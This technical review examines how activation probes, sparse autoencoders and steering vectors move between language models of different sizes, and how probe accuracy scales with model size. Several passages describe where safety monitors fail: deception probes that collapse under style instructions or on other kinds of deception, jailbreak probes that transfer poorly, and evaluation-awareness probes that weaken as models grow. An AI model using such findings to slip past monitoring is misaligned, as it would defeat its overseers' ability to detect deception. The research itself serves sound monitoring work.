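To use the researcher's probe on the larger model, the colleague maps each activation down and scores the result with the old weights. For an activation h, with w as a column and c as the probe's constant (b now belongs to the map), the score is

score = (hP + b)w + c = h(Pw) + (bw + c)

This is a linear probe on the larger model. Its direction is Pw, which has one weight for each of the larger model's columns, and its constant is bw + c. The colleague can compute both once and then discard the map.

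Suppose the large model has width 3 and the small one has width 2. Let h = (1, 2, −1), let P have the rows (1, 0), (0.5, 1) and (0, 2), and let b = (0.5, 0). Then hP = (2, 0), and the mapped-down activation is hP + b = (2.5, 0). If the small model's probe has weights w = (0.4, −1) and constant c = −0.3, the score is 1.0 − 0.3 = 0.7. The probe can also be converted to read h directly, with weights Pw = (0.4, −0.8, −2) and constant bw + c = 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1. Then h(Pw) = 0.4 − 1.6 + 2 = 0.8, and the score is again 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7.

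The direction Pw is a combination of P's columns, and P has one column for each dimension of the small model. With a stitch from GPT-2 small to the largest GPT-3, every moved probe would therefore lie in a subspace of at most 768 dimensions within GPT-3's 12,288. If GPT-3 separated favourable from unfavourable reviews along a direction outside that subspace, no choice of w could find it. The fitting also favours what the small model already represents, because the down map is fitted mainly to reproduce the small model's activations. A moved probe is therefore poorly suited to discovering something that only the larger model represents.

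The probe w is a set of weights for reading activations, so it moves through the map that runs in the opposite direction to the up map Q. Q is the right map for a steering vector, which researchers add to a model's activations while it writes to change its output. A steering vector is a displacement, so it is multiplied by Q, as an activation would be. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared the two rules and found that each kind of vector transferred well only under its own rule.

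### Results within one family

Chen and colleagues tested their stitches by running GPT-2 small's first six layers, mapping the activations into GPT-2 medium, and using its remaining layers to predict the next token. The loss was 3.08, compared with 2.77 for GPT-2 medium alone and 3.07 for GPT-2 small alone. The stitched pair was thus no better than the small model, and it gave the correct token about a quarter less probability, on a geometric average, than GPT-2 medium did.

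| Pair | Loss of larger model alone | Small model's activations, mapped up | Larger model's activations, mapped down and back up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.14 | 3.99 | 3.29 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 2.77 | 3.08 | 2.81 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.66 |

The last column matters most for moved probes, which receive only the mapped-down activation. GPT-2 medium's activations lose very little when mapped down to GPT-2 small and back, but GPT-2 small has three-quarters as many dimensions as GPT-2 medium and only a sixteenth as many as the largest GPT-3.

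Chen and colleagues trained probes on Pythia 70M, an open-weight model from EleutherAI with a width of 512, and mapped them to Pythia 160M, which has a width of 768. Averaged over eight yes/no classification datasets, mapped probes that read the whole activation were about as accurate as probes trained directly on the larger model. They also mapped probes that read between one and 50 latents of a sparse autoencoder. Without any retraining, these beat probes on randomly chosen latents on most datasets, but they did poorly on code and on language identification. Retraining the weights on the same latents almost closed the gap, so most of the error came from the old weights and not from information lost in the mapping. Results on GPT-2 were similar.

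Whole sparse autoencoders transferred much less well. The original autoencoder left 11% of the variance in the activations unexplained on GPT-2 small, and 39% when moved to GPT-2 medium without further training. Replacing the model's activations with the reconstructions raised the loss by 0.08 on the small model and by 0.96 on the medium one. For the Pythia pair, the increases were 0.36 and 2.16. An autoencoder has to rebuild the entire activation, including the dimensions that the stitch can't reach, while a probe needs only one usable direction. On Pythia, however, training from the moved autoencoder took 30–50% less computation to reach high accuracy than training from scratch.

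Steering vectors gave the most uneven results. Chen and colleagues computed one for each of 20 European languages by taking the difference between average activations on that language and on English. They moved these vectors from Gemma 2 2B to Gemma 2 9B and counted how often the larger model answered 163 English prompts in the target language.

| Language | 9B's own vector | Vector moved from 2B |
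|---|---|---|
| German | 85% | 83% |
| Spanish | 80% | 69% |
| Swedish | 79% | 31% |
| Greek | 87% | 4% |
| Czech | 55% | 0% |
| French | 9% | 69% |

The moved vectors generally worked better for languages that were common in the web text used to fit the stitch. That may also explain the trouble with code and language probes, though Chen and colleagues didn't test this. The larger model's own vector can be a poor baseline. For French, a vector moved from the small model beat it by 60 points.

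In the GPT-2 tests, latents that respond to structure, such as the last comma in a list, kept their function fairly consistently after transfer. Latents that respond to meaning, which include sentiment latents, tended to transfer either well or badly, so a good result for one such probe is little evidence that the next will transfer.

### Other families and larger gaps

Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, suggest that stitches work because models trained on the same data learn features from one shared space, and each model stores a projection of it into its own smaller space. They hypothesize that an affine map therefore connects the activations of any two models that share a tokenizer (the rules for splitting text into tokens) and training data. To test this, they fitted a map from Gemma 2 2B to Gemma 2 9B on ten million tokens and used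 it to move steering vectors for 13 traits, such as narcissism and openness. Across prompts, the effects of the moved vectors correlated with those of the larger model's own vectors, with correlations between 0.73 and 0.98.

GPT-2 and GPT-3 use the same tokens but were trained on different mixtures of text, so they meet the condition of a shared vocabulary but only partly meet that of similar training data. GPT-4 uses a different vocabulary, which complicates stitching it to either earlier model because their tokens don't line up one to one.

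Sadeghi and Becker avoided that difficulty by taking one activation per text, at the last token. They used 12,800 pieces of neutral text to fit maps between Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B, which come from three different companies. They tested two concepts, truthfulness and the sentiment of Yelp reviews. For both concepts and in every direction, moved probes kept 81–91% of the amount by which the target model's own probe exceeded an AUROC of 0.5. If the target's own probe has an AUROC of 0.97, a typical value in their results, the moved probe gets roughly 0.88 to 0.93. Its error (1 − AUROC) is then between 0.07 and 0.12, up from 0.03, so the percentages make the loss look smaller than it is. Moved steering vectors kept 44–93% of their effect.

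The maps also fitted the reviews and truthfulness questions worse than neutral text, with an r² of 0.13–0.47 against 0.48–0.70. Lee and Kondor found that the choice of text can decide the outcome. When they fitted maps on film reviews, sentiment probes transferred and safety probes did not. With text from the safety domain, they moved five probes from Qwen2.5 7B to Mistral 7B without any labels from Mistral:

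| Property | Qwen probe on Qwen | Same probe moved to Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.975 | 0.972 |
| Toxicity | 0.976 | 0.926 |
| Content moderation | 0.890 | 0.820 |
| Harmful content | 0.791 | 0.773 |
| Jailbreak attempts | 0.974 | 0.669 |

For sentiment and toxicity, the moved probes matched or beat new ones trained on 500 labelled examples from the target model. The jailbreak probe, which might matter most to a company, lost nearly two-thirds of its AUROC margin above chance when moved.

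Bakker and Louizos did without a learned map. They chose 300 texts as anchors and measured the angle between a new text's activation x and each anchor's activation a:

angle = arccos(x·a / (|x||a|))

Each text becomes a list of 300 angles in the same order for every model, whatever its width. Joining the activations from all layers into one long list before measuring the angles also removes the need to pair up layers. A probe trained on Llama 3.2 1B's angles to tell which of two exam answers was correct got an AUROC of 0.948 on Llama 3.1 70B, compared with 0.960 for a probe trained on the 70B model itself. A probe trained on the 70B model performed close to chance on the 1B model, but even the 1B model's own probe reached only 0.682, so there was little signal to detect.

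The method failed for probes that predicted whether a model's solution to a maths problem would be correct. They scored 0.524 when moved to OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. A probe trained on gpt-oss-20b itself scored about 0.785, so the model's activations contained information about correctness that the moved probes missed.

*VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) covered the largest gap in model size, but it transferred a steering vector instead of a probe. The vector discourages a model from rechecking its work. Vitenko built it on Qwen3 1.7B and mapped it to three larger Qwen3 models, the largest with 235 billion parameters. On that model, the vector shortened answers to 400 maths questions by 35%. In a separate trial, a random vector put through the same kind of map made answers slightly longer. Vitenko had to tune the vector's strength for each model, and the largest model's accuracy on competition problems fell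 by 5.6 percentage points. That model uses only about 22 billion of its parameters for any one token, so the gap in size is smaller than the total parameter counts suggest.

| Pair | Ratio of parameter counts | What was moved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small to medium | about 3 | sparse autoencoders and probes on their latents |
| Gemma 2 2B to 9B | about 4 | steering vectors and sparse autoencoders |
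| Llama 1B to 70B | 70 | a probe on angles to anchor texts |
| Qwen3 1.7B to 235B | about 140 | a steering vector |
| GPT-2 small to largest GPT-3 | about 1,400 | nothing |

None of these pairs differs in size by nearly as much as GPT-2 and GPT-3, and GPT-4's size is unknown. The two pairs with the widest gaps also come from one developer's family of models, released close together and trained in similar ways. Bello and colleagues list the jump from 100 million to 70 billion parameters as an open question. Moving from GPT-2 to GPT-4 would add a different vocabulary and a change from a base model to an assistant. Chen and colleagues got weaker results when they tried to steer chat models to follow formatting instructions. They suspect the cause is the special tokens that mark turns in a conversation, which never occur in the web text used to fit the stitch.

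### When moving a probe beats retraining it

Fitting a stitch requires access to the larger model's activations, and anyone who has them could train a new probe instead. Moving a probe therefore doesn't remove the need for that access. Its main advantage is that it needs no new training labels.

That advantage doesn't help with the sentiment probe. The labels describe the reviews, not GPT-2 small, so the colleague can run the same 2,000 reviews through the larger model and reuse every label. At 100 tokens each, the reviews total 200,000 tokens, whereas Chen and colleagues fitted their stitch on about 92 million. Sadeghi and Becker's 12,800 texts suggest that a smaller sample may be enough, but even then the stitch would be extra work for a probe that is likely to be worse.

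Training a probe to predict a model's own behaviour, such as whether its solution will be correct or its reply unsafe, requires running the new model and grading what it writes. Moving an existing probe could save much of this work, but probes of this kind failed most often when Bakker and Louizos tried them on new model families. Their results were worse still when they measured how many positive cases a probe caught at a 10% false-positive rate.

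The colleague would also need some graded examples to find out whether a moved probe works. Lee and Kondor propose a check that needs no labels from the target model, but it gives too many false warnings to replace a labelled test set. The check measures how much of a probe's direction lies in the space spanned by a set of other probes, and a low share counts as a warning. For five of the 21 properties they examined, the check gave a warning although the moved probe reached an AUROC of at least 0.75 on all three target models.

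Moving a probe makes more sense than training a new one when the labelled texts are private and can't leave the organisation that holds them, or when there are dozens of probes to move, since one stitch works for all of them. Moving a probe can also test a finding. A new probe with a high AUROC shows only that the larger model's activations contain the property somewhere. If a probe moved from GPT-2 small also scores well, the two models represent the property along directions that the stitch matches up, which is much closer to what the researcher claimed. A low score is harder to interpret, because the stitch may have failed even though the finding holds. Interpreting it requires training a new probe on the larger model as well, to check that the property is there at all.

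## Whether probes read more from larger models

A new probe trained on the larger model can reuse the old labels, but its performance is hard to predict. The larger model may separate favourable reviews from unfavourable ones, or true statements from false ones, more cleanly than GPT-2 small does. But its activations also have more dimensions, so the new probe has more weights to fit and might need many more labels.

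In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) found that probes on larger open-weight models reach a lower final error and need fewer labels to get close to it. Both trends were regular enough to write as formulas.

### Six datasets and 20 models

Public datasets were too easy for comparing probes across model sizes. On 14 of them, a classifier that only counts words had AUROCs between 0.70 and 1.00. On seven of the 14, a probe on Qwen2.5 7B reached 0.90 or more with 32 labels, which leaves little room for a larger model to do better.

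Wu and Wei therefore built six datasets from minimal pairs, which are pairs of texts that differ only in the few words that decide the label. The truth dataset, for example, pairs the true statement that Bruce Darnell served in the United States Army with the false statement that he served in the Marine Corps. Word counts do little to predict the label here, because each wrong answer is correct for another person.

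The sycophancy dataset turns these pairs into conversations in which an assistant agrees with a user, and the probe must detect whether the user's claim was false. For general harm, Anthropic's Claude rewrote harmful requests and wrote a harmless counterpart for each. For example, a question about which printer makes passable twenty-pound notes is paired with the same question about stage money. The jailbreak dataset wraps such requests in text designed to make a model comply, and the prompt-injection dataset hides them in emails, web pages and other data that an AI agent reads. In the policy-violation dataset, the same content appears with two different policy clauses and breaks only one of them. Each dataset has at least a million training examples and 36,000 test examples.

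The 20 models are all base models, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Seven are Qwen2.5 models of different sizes, and the rest come from the Qwen3.5, Gemma-4, Ministral-3 and OLMo-3 families. Wu and Wei trained probes on each model with ten label counts, from 32 to a million, and repeated every run three times.

They compared a last-token probe with an all-layer probe. The last-token probe is a logistic regression on one activation, like the sentiment probe. The all-layer probe, which Anthropic developed for its own safety filters, uses every layer to score each token, smooths the scores along the text and takes the highest. On Qwen2.5 7B it has 100,352 weights, while the last-token probe has 3,584.

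### Error with plenty of labels

As labels accumulate, the error of a probe falls and then levels off. The level it settles at is its floor. On truth judgement, the all-layer probe's error with a million labels was 0.18 on the smallest Qwen2.5 and 0.056 on the largest. The seven errors follow a power law:

E(N) = A · N^(−α)

N is the model's number of parameters in billions, and the fit gives A = 0.15 and α = 0.22. A is the error at one billion parameters, and α determines how quickly the error falls as N grows. Doubling the model's size multiplies the error by 2^(−0.22), or 0.86, and a tenfold increase multiplies it by 0.60. Every model's error was within 0.012 of the formula's value.

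Each tenfold increase in parameters reduces the error (1 − AUROC) by about the same factor, so the gain in AUROC shrinks as models grow. Raising AUROC from 0.82 to 0.89 takes about ten times as many parameters, as does raising it from 0.90 to 0.94.

### Fewer labels, despite more weights

For a probe trained on D labels, Wu and Wei extend the formula to

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) · B / (B + D√N)

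With no labels, the fraction at the end equals 1 and the error is 0.5, the same as guessing. As the number of labels grows, the fraction approaches 0 and the error approaches the floor E(N). The fraction equals one half when D√N = B, so with D = B/√N labels the probe's error is halfway between guessing and its floor. For Qwen2.5 on truth judgement, B is 3,400 for all seven model sizes.

Wu and Wei arrived at the square root empirically. They first fitted a separate halfway point for each model, then noticed that it fell roughly as the square root of the model's size.

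| Qwen2.5 model | Width | Weights in the all-layer probe | Labels to get halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 896 | 21,504 | 8,177 |
| 1.5B | 1,536 | 43,008 | 2,036 |
| 3B | 2,048 | 73,728 | 975 |
| 7B | 3,584 | 100,352 | 2,132 |
| 14B | 5,120 | 245,760 | 846 |
| 32B | 5,120 | 327,680 | 1,356 |
| 72B | 8,192 | 655,360 | 243 |

From the smallest model to the largest, the number of weights in the probe grows about thirtyfold, while the number of labels it needs falls by a slightly larger factor. The colleague feared the opposite. The number of weights is a poor guide to how many labels a probe needs, probably because the penalty on large weights keeps the probe from fitting as flexibly as its size would allow, and because a cleaner separation between the two classes is easier to find. Wu and Wei do not test this explanation.

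B/√N also fits individual model sizes only roughly, with errors of up to a factor of about two. The 7B model, for example, needed more than twice as many labels as the 3B model.

The last-token probe gets halfway to its floor with far fewer labels than the all-layer probe, about 1,800 on the 0.5B model, 99 on the 7B model and 15 on the 72B model, but it approaches the floor more gradually afterwards. It beats the all-layer probe at every model size when labels are few, and the all-layer probe overtakes it somewhere between 10,000 and 32,000 labels. With a million labels, the all-layer probe leads by 0.08 in AUROC on the 0.5B model and by less than 0.005 on the 32B and 72B models. A researcher with 1,600 labelled reviews is therefore better off with the last-token probe, and on a large model she loses little by keeping it even with many more labels.

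### How much the model family matters

All five families follow the same formulas on truth judgement, but their constants differ widely. The last two columns of the table compare the families at eight billion parameters, using each family's own constants.

| Family | Sizes tested | Doubling the size multiplies the floor by | Floor at 8B | Labels to get halfway at 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | seven, 0.5B to 72B | 0.86 | 0.09 | 1,200 |
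| Qwen3.5 | four, 0.8B to 9B | 0.76 | 0.06 | 140 |
| Gemma-4 | four, up to 31B | 0.79 | 0.07 | 440 |
| Ministral-3 | three, 3B to 14B | 0.93 | 0.09 | 510 |
| OLMo-3 | two, 7B and 32B | 0.89 | 0.11 | 1,000 |

At equal size, the error on OLMo-3 is nearly twice that on Qwen3.5. Within Qwen2.5, you would need a model more than 20 times larger to halve the error. So when you move a probe from a small model of one family to a large model of another, the change of family can affect the error more than the change of size.

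The slopes are also uncertain for model families with few sizes. When Wu and Wei fitted pairs of Qwen2.5 models of neighbouring sizes, α ranged from −0.08 to 0.57. The estimate settled once the largest model in the fit was about ten times the size of the smallest, a range that Ministral-3 and OLMo-3 don't cover.

How much the floor falls with size also depends on the task. Within Qwen2.5, doubling the model's size multiplies the floor by 0.75 for general harm and sycophancy and by 0.89 for policy violation. But error fell as the models grew in all 30 combinations of task and family, with either kind of probe.

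### Predicting the next size up

To test whether the power law holds beyond the models it was fitted to, Wu and Wei fitted it to the smallest three or more models of a family and predicted the floor of the next size. Across 72 cases, the prediction was within 0.02 of the measured error in 72% and within 0.05 in 97%. A straight line through the two largest known models, which many people would draw by eye, was within 0.02 in 54%.

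However, a prediction that is off by 0.02 is a large miss when the true value is 0.06. The median prediction was off by 19% of the measured error, compared with 26% for assuming that the next model would do no better than the last one. Predictions for whole learning curves, at every number of labels from 32 to a million, were within 0.02 in only 47% of cases.

Extrapolating to much larger models worked about as well at the floor. Using the three Qwen2.5 models of up to 3B, the formula predicted the errors on the 32B and 72B models to within 0.02 in 68% of cases, compared with 23% when assuming no improvement over the 3B model. Going from 3B to 72B is a 24-fold increase in size, far less than the 1,400-fold increase from GPT-2 small to GPT-3.

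The formulas are useful even when they are somewhat inaccurate, because many decisions only require a comparison. In one test, Wu and Wei had models up to 7B with 10,000 labels each and wanted an error of 0.13 on truth judgement. The formulas predicted that this would take 14,900 labels on the 7B model or 7,230 on the 14B model. Multiplying labels by billions of parameters, a rough measure of computation, gives about 113,000 and 107,000, so the larger model should need slightly less computation, and the measurements confirmed this. Across 45 cases where one option needed at least twice as much computation as the other, the formulas correctly predicted which needed less in 33.

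### The formulas at the sizes of GPT-2 small and GPT-3

GPT-2 small has 0.124 billion parameters, so the Qwen2.5 constants for truth judgement give a floor of

0.15 × 0.124^(−0.22) = 0.15 × 1.58 ≈ 0.24

and a halfway point of 3,400/√0.124 = 3,400/0.352, or about 9,700 labels. For the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters,

0.15 × 175^(−0.22) = 0.15 × 0.32 ≈ 0.05

and the halfway point is 3,400/√175 = 3,400/13.2, or about 260 labels.

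With 1,600 labels, as many as the researcher used for training, the full formula gives an error of 0.46 (AUROC 0.54) at GPT-2 small's size and 0.11 (AUROC 0.89) at GPT-3's. The same kind of probe trained on the same labels would therefore appear to fail on the smaller model and succeed on the larger one.

These numbers only illustrate how the formulas work. GPT-2 small is a quarter the size of the smallest model that Wu and Wei fitted, GPT-3 is 2.4 times the size of the largest, and neither belongs to a family they fitted. With the constants for the other four fitted families, the same formulas give floors between 0.13 and 0.31 for GPT-2 small and between 0.02 and 0.06 for GPT-3.

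The number of labels needed is even less certain. Wu and Wei also let the power of N vary instead of fixing it at one half, and the best value on truth judgement ranged from 0.11 for Ministral-3 to 0.64 for Qwen3.5. From GPT-2 small to GPT-3, the labels needed would fall by a factor of about 2 with a power of 0.11 and about 100 with a power of 0.64.

The real errors for GPT-2 and GPT-3 are probably higher because the models are older. Qwen1.5, released in early 2024, gave last-token errors of 0.14 to 0.29 at sizes from 0.5B to 4B, worse than every newer family at a similar size, and GPT-2 and GPT-3 are several years older still. Training time also affects the error. Wu and Wei probed unfinished versions of OLMo-3 and found that the error on the 7B model fell from 0.286 early in training to 0.111 in the released version. The 32B model had an error of 0.177 early in its own training, higher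 than that of the released 7B model.

OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4's size, so there is no N to put in the formula. Even a published count might be ambiguous, because some models are mixtures of experts, which use only part of their parameters for each token. Wu and Wei tested one that has about 35 billion parameters and uses three billion for each token. Its error was 0.044, between the 0.028 that the family's formula gives for 35 billion parameters and the 0.089 it gives for three billion.

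### Other measurements of the trend

Nordby, Pais and Parrack (2026) report that AUROC rises by about 5% for each tenfold increase in parameters. This is in line with Wu and Wei's formula when the AUROC is around 0.85 to 0.90. The rate can't hold over a long range of model sizes, because AUROC can't exceed 1. At that rate, a probe with an AUROC of 0.90 on a model the size of GPT-2 small would pass 1 before the model reached the size of GPT-3.

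Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, found a much flatter trend. They trained linear probes on 60 models to predict how hard a problem is, and scored each probe by rank correlation, which is 1 when the probe puts the problems in the right order. They then fitted a power law relating the gap between the correlation and 1 to model size. A tenfold increase in size reduced that gap by about 14% for programming contest problems, 10% for competition maths and 5% for school maths, compared with a 40% reduction in error for truth judgement on Qwen2.5.

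The maths probes used only 500 questions each, so they may miss some of the information in larger models. The 60 models included different families and specialised versions, and size explained only 40% of the variation in probe performance for competition maths and 12% for school maths. The source of the difficulty labels also seems to matter. The labels for programming and competition problems came from human results, while those for school maths came from how often language models solved the problems. The school maths probes were the weakest and improved least with model size.

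In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect conversations in which a mistake could cause serious harm, such as a request for medical advice. They used training examples written by GPT-4o, then tested the probes on quite different texts from existing collections, including medical records and attempts to provoke harmful replies. The average AUROC was 0.887 for a probe on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.913 for one on Gemma 3 27B.

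The error therefore fell from 0.113 to 0.087, a factor of 0.77, and Wu and Wei's truth formula gives the same factor for those two sizes. Some of the agreement must be luck, since the two models come from different companies and the task is different. Still, it suggests that the benefit of size can hold when the text changes. The benefit doesn't hold for every property. In one family, the AUROC of probes for whether a model recognises a test falls as the models grow, as the next section describes.

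### Properties that appear only above a certain size

A smooth power law can't describe a property that small models don't represent at all. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, studied whether a model tracks which item belongs to which name. Each text lists several names with a task for each, followed by distracting tokens and a prompt for one name's task. A logistic regression predicts the correct task from the activation at the final token in a middle layer. With six names, chance accuracy is 16.7%.

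The experiments used EleutherAI's Pythia models, which share a design and come in many sizes. On the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters, the probe did about as well as random choice. On the models with 1 billion, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, it was right 65–71% of the time. Accuracy rose little between 1 billion and 6.9 billion, so it seems to jump between 410 million and 1 billion parameters rather than rise steadily with size.

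GPT-2 small, with 124 million parameters, is smaller than the smallest Pythia model in the study. A researcher who ran the experiment only on GPT-2 small would probably have found nothing, and might have concluded that linear probes can't read such links in language models, which is false for models ten times the size.

A probe can also fail because it has too few labels. Under Wu and Wei's formula, a truth probe at GPT-2 small's size would perform close to chance with 1,600 labels, even though its floor is 0.24. Ravulapalli and Chadha had 20 training examples for each possible answer in one of their comparisons, so part of the step at 1B could come from small models needing more labels than that. They also probed a fixed middle layer, and a small model might represent the links in a different one. If a probe fails on GPT-2 small, the property may be missing, hard to find with the available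 labels, or at another layer.

The model size at which a property appears also depends on how researchers test for it. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, cites earlier work by Boxo and colleagues in which deception probes did little better than guessing on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters but were right 80–90% of the time on models with 7 to 14 billion. Yet Kumar's own deception probe reached an AUROC of 0.999 on a Gemma model with one billion parameters. The examples in his dataset came with instructions to be honest or to lie, which may be much easier to detect than deception itself.

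One check that takes little compute is to repeat a failed GPT-2 small experiment on the largest GPT-2, which has about 1.5 billion parameters. If the probe works there, the failure on the small model was probably due to size. If it fails there too, that is still only weak evidence about a model with 175 billion parameters.

Probe error fell as model size grew in every combination that Wu and Wei tried, so a property that a probe can read in GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) will usually be at least as easy to read in a larger model with a newly fitted probe.

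### Which signals grow

Even within one task, some of the information a probe reads can increase with model size while other information stays the same. Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) showed this for spelling in *Character Information in Language Models*. A probe can often find the last letter of "cat" in a model's activations, but the model may have stored that letter with the word or worked it out because the prompt required it.

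To separate the two, they trained the same kind of probe on activations from the word's own tokens, in a sentence that states only that the word appears in it, and from the final token of a prompt that asks for the last letter. They repeated this for eleven character tasks on 16 open-weight models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Accuracy counts only above a word-only baseline, which is the accuracy a predictor can reach from simple facts such as the word's length and which letters it contains.

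In all 16 models, the word's own tokens carried information about its first, last and most frequent letters. About 70% of that was already present in the token embeddings, before the first layer. This information did not grow reliably with model size, but the signal at the end of the question did for four of the tasks.

| Probe for a word's last letter | Qwen3 0.6B | Phi-4 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Word's own tokens, no question | 0.307 | 0.344 |
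| Final token of the question | 0.257 | 0.434 |

The numbers are accuracy above the word-only baseline. The end of the question holds less information about the last letter than the word itself does in the small model, but more in the large model. This increase with model size happens only in the later layers. When Acharya and colleagues restricted the probes to the first quarter of each model, model size made no difference.

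The cause of the late signal is unclear. The larger models may be combining information from several tokens, computing the answer, or rewriting what they already had into a form a linear probe can use, and a probe can't distinguish between these possibilities.

A finding in GPT-2 small about information stored with a word has a fair chance of looking the same in a larger model. If the finding is about what the model produces in response to a question, it may badly understate the signal in the larger model, or GPT-2 small may lack the signal altogether. These expectations are also extrapolations, because the study's smallest model is about five times the size of GPT-2 small.

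### When the labels, models or texts are less tidy

Wu and Wei found their laws under favourable conditions. Their labels are mostly clean, their main results use dense base models, and each test set comes from the same source as its training set. They do test their truth probes on kinds of fact absent from training, such as who is married to whom, but all the facts come from one database and all the sentences from one set of templates. The jailbreak tests use wrappers from the same collection as the training examples.

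Wrong labels limit how low a probe's measured error can go, however large the model. Suppose 5% of the labels in a balanced test set are wrong at random. Even a probe that ranks every text correctly will then have a measured error of 0.05. The probe is scored on pairs of texts with opposite labels. A pair scores 1 if both labels are right and 0 if both are wrong. If one label is wrong, the two texts belong to the same class, so the pair scores about 0.5 on average. The overall average is 0.95² + 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.95. The resulting error of 0.05 is about the floor that the formula gives at GPT-3's size.

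Wu and Wei saw no such limit in their own data. When they added a constant error to the formula, its best-fit value was zero on five of the six tasks. The exception was policy violation, whose labels mix human votes with judgements by language models, and there the constant was only 0.002. But policy violation also had the flattest slopes. On Gemma-4, doubling the model's size reduced the error on that task by only about 3%.

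Wu and Wei compared all seven Qwen2.5 base models with the versions trained to follow instructions, using a last-token probe on truth judgement. With 100,000 labels, the probe's error on the instruction-following versions was 0.60 to 0.87 times that on the base models, and it fell with size at a similar rate. But formulas fitted on the base models overestimated the error on the instruction-following versions in all 56 comparisons, by 0.084 on average. Constants from base models would therefore be a poor guide to GPT-4 even if its size were public.

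Changing the texts can hurt a probe's performance far more. Kumar trained deception probes on four sizes of Gemma 3, using answers each model gave to factual questions when told to be honest or to lie. He then added an instruction to answer in a particular style, such as that of a pirate, robot or poet, and tested the same probes on the new answers.

| | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
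| AUROC on the original kind of text | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Average AUROC over eight new styles | 0.652 | 0.759 | 0.609 | 0.485 |

On the original texts, the scores are too close to 1 to show any benefit from model size. On the new styles, the largest model's probe performs worst, no better than guessing. Kumar attributes this to larger models following the style instruction more faithfully, which overwrites the small differences in wording that the probe had learned to use.

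He then retrained the probes on the 4B and 27B models with four of the styles included. Their average AUROC on the other four styles was 0.979 and 0.983, and he concludes that narrow training data caused the entire decline with size. But the retrained 27B probe also read layer 34 instead of 27, and at layer 34 even the probe without any style training averaged about 0.92 on the eight styles. Most of the recovery from 0.485 therefore seems to come from the change of layer, with varied training data adding the last 0.07 or so.

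Neither fix changes what the probe detects. In 29–41% of the examples labelled deceptive, the model was told to lie but gave the right answer. The probe scored these as high as the real lies, so it was detecting the instruction to lie more than the lie.

Kumar also tested each probe on other kinds of deception. He trained one probe on characters who deceive in role-play, then tested it on statements that contradict what the model itself appears to believe. Its AUROC was 0.797 on the 1B model, 0.854 on the 4B, 0.433 on the 12B and 0.222 on the 27B. A score of 0.222 means the probe usually rated the honest statement as more deceptive. The same probe scored 1.00 on role-play in the 27B model, so anyone who had tested it only on held-out role-play would have judged the largest model the easiest to monitor.

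## Choosing the layer and token to read

Changing the layer improved Kumar's deception probe on the largest Gemma more than varying the training data did. Anyone who moves a probe to a new model has to choose the layer again, and the obvious shortcut is to keep the same relative depth. For example, if a sentiment probe worked best after layer 6 of 12 in GPT-2 small, you would read after layer 48 of 96 in the largest GPT-3.

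### Scaling up the layer number

The shortcut works fairly well within one model family and for one task. Wu and Wei fitted last-token probes for truth judgement at every layer of the seven Qwen2.5 base models, with 100,000 labels each.

| Qwen2.5 model | Layers | Best layer | Relative depth | Layers from the end | Extra error at the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 24 | 16 | 0.67 | 8 | 0.084 |
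| 1.5B | 28 | 18 | 0.64 | 10 | 0.085 |
| 3B | 36 | 27 | 0.75 | 9 | 0.056 |
| 7B | 28 | 19 | 0.68 | 9 | 0.049 |
| 14B | 48 | 31 | 0.65 | 17 | 0.022 |
| 32B | 64 | 45 | 0.70 | 19 | 0.025 |
| 72B | 80 | 64 | 0.80 | 16 | 0.018 |

The relative depth of the best layer stays between 0.64 and 0.80. Probing a few layers away usually reduces performance only slightly. For Sadeghi and Becker's truthfulness and sentiment probes, AUROC varied by at most 0.04 between layers from a relative depth of 3/8 upward. Reading the last layer reduces performance more, especially in small models.

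For probes that detect hallucinations (false statements a model makes up), the best relative depth in a small model doesn't carry over to a larger one. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports that the best layer for these probes is at a relative depth of 0.09 in GPT-2 small and 0.59 in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2. Applying the small model's relative depth to GPT-2 XL would have selected about layer 4 of 48, but the best was about layer 28. The best relative depth doesn't change steadily with size in EleutherAI's Pythia models either. It is 0.45 at 160 million parameters, 0.47 at 1.4 billion and 0.25 at 6.9 billion.

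For hallucination probes on Qwen3, *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) suggests choosing the layer by its distance from the end rather than by relative depth. At the last token before the answer, the best layer was typically 9, 11 and 11 layers from the end in models with 28, 36 and 64 layers. Under that rule, layer 6 of GPT-2 small corresponds to layer 90 of the largest GPT-3, while relative depth gives layer 48. The rule fits the Qwen2.5 truth probes poorly, since their distance from the end nearly doubles between the 7B and 14B models.

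The best depth also depends on what the probe looks for. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, probed 25 models, from BERT and GPT-2 to Llama 3.1. Linear classifiers identified a word's dictionary form ("walk" for "walked") best in the first few layers, but identified its grammatical form, such as past tense, about equally well at every depth. These patterns held in both old and new models, so the GPT-2 finding transferred. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) probed GPT-2 small and BERT for social bias and found that layer 1 or 2 worked best in five of eight combinations of model and type of bias. It attributes this to the specific words that signalled bias in its texts.

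One run of the model produces the activations at every layer, so the colleague can fit a probe at each one instead of relying on a rule to choose the layer. For one token from each of the 2,000 reviews, the activations at all 97 reading points of the largest GPT-3 are about 2.4 billion numbers, or 4.8 gigabytes at two bytes each. Fitting 97 logistic regressions takes little compute compared with running the model.

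### The dispute over evaluation awareness

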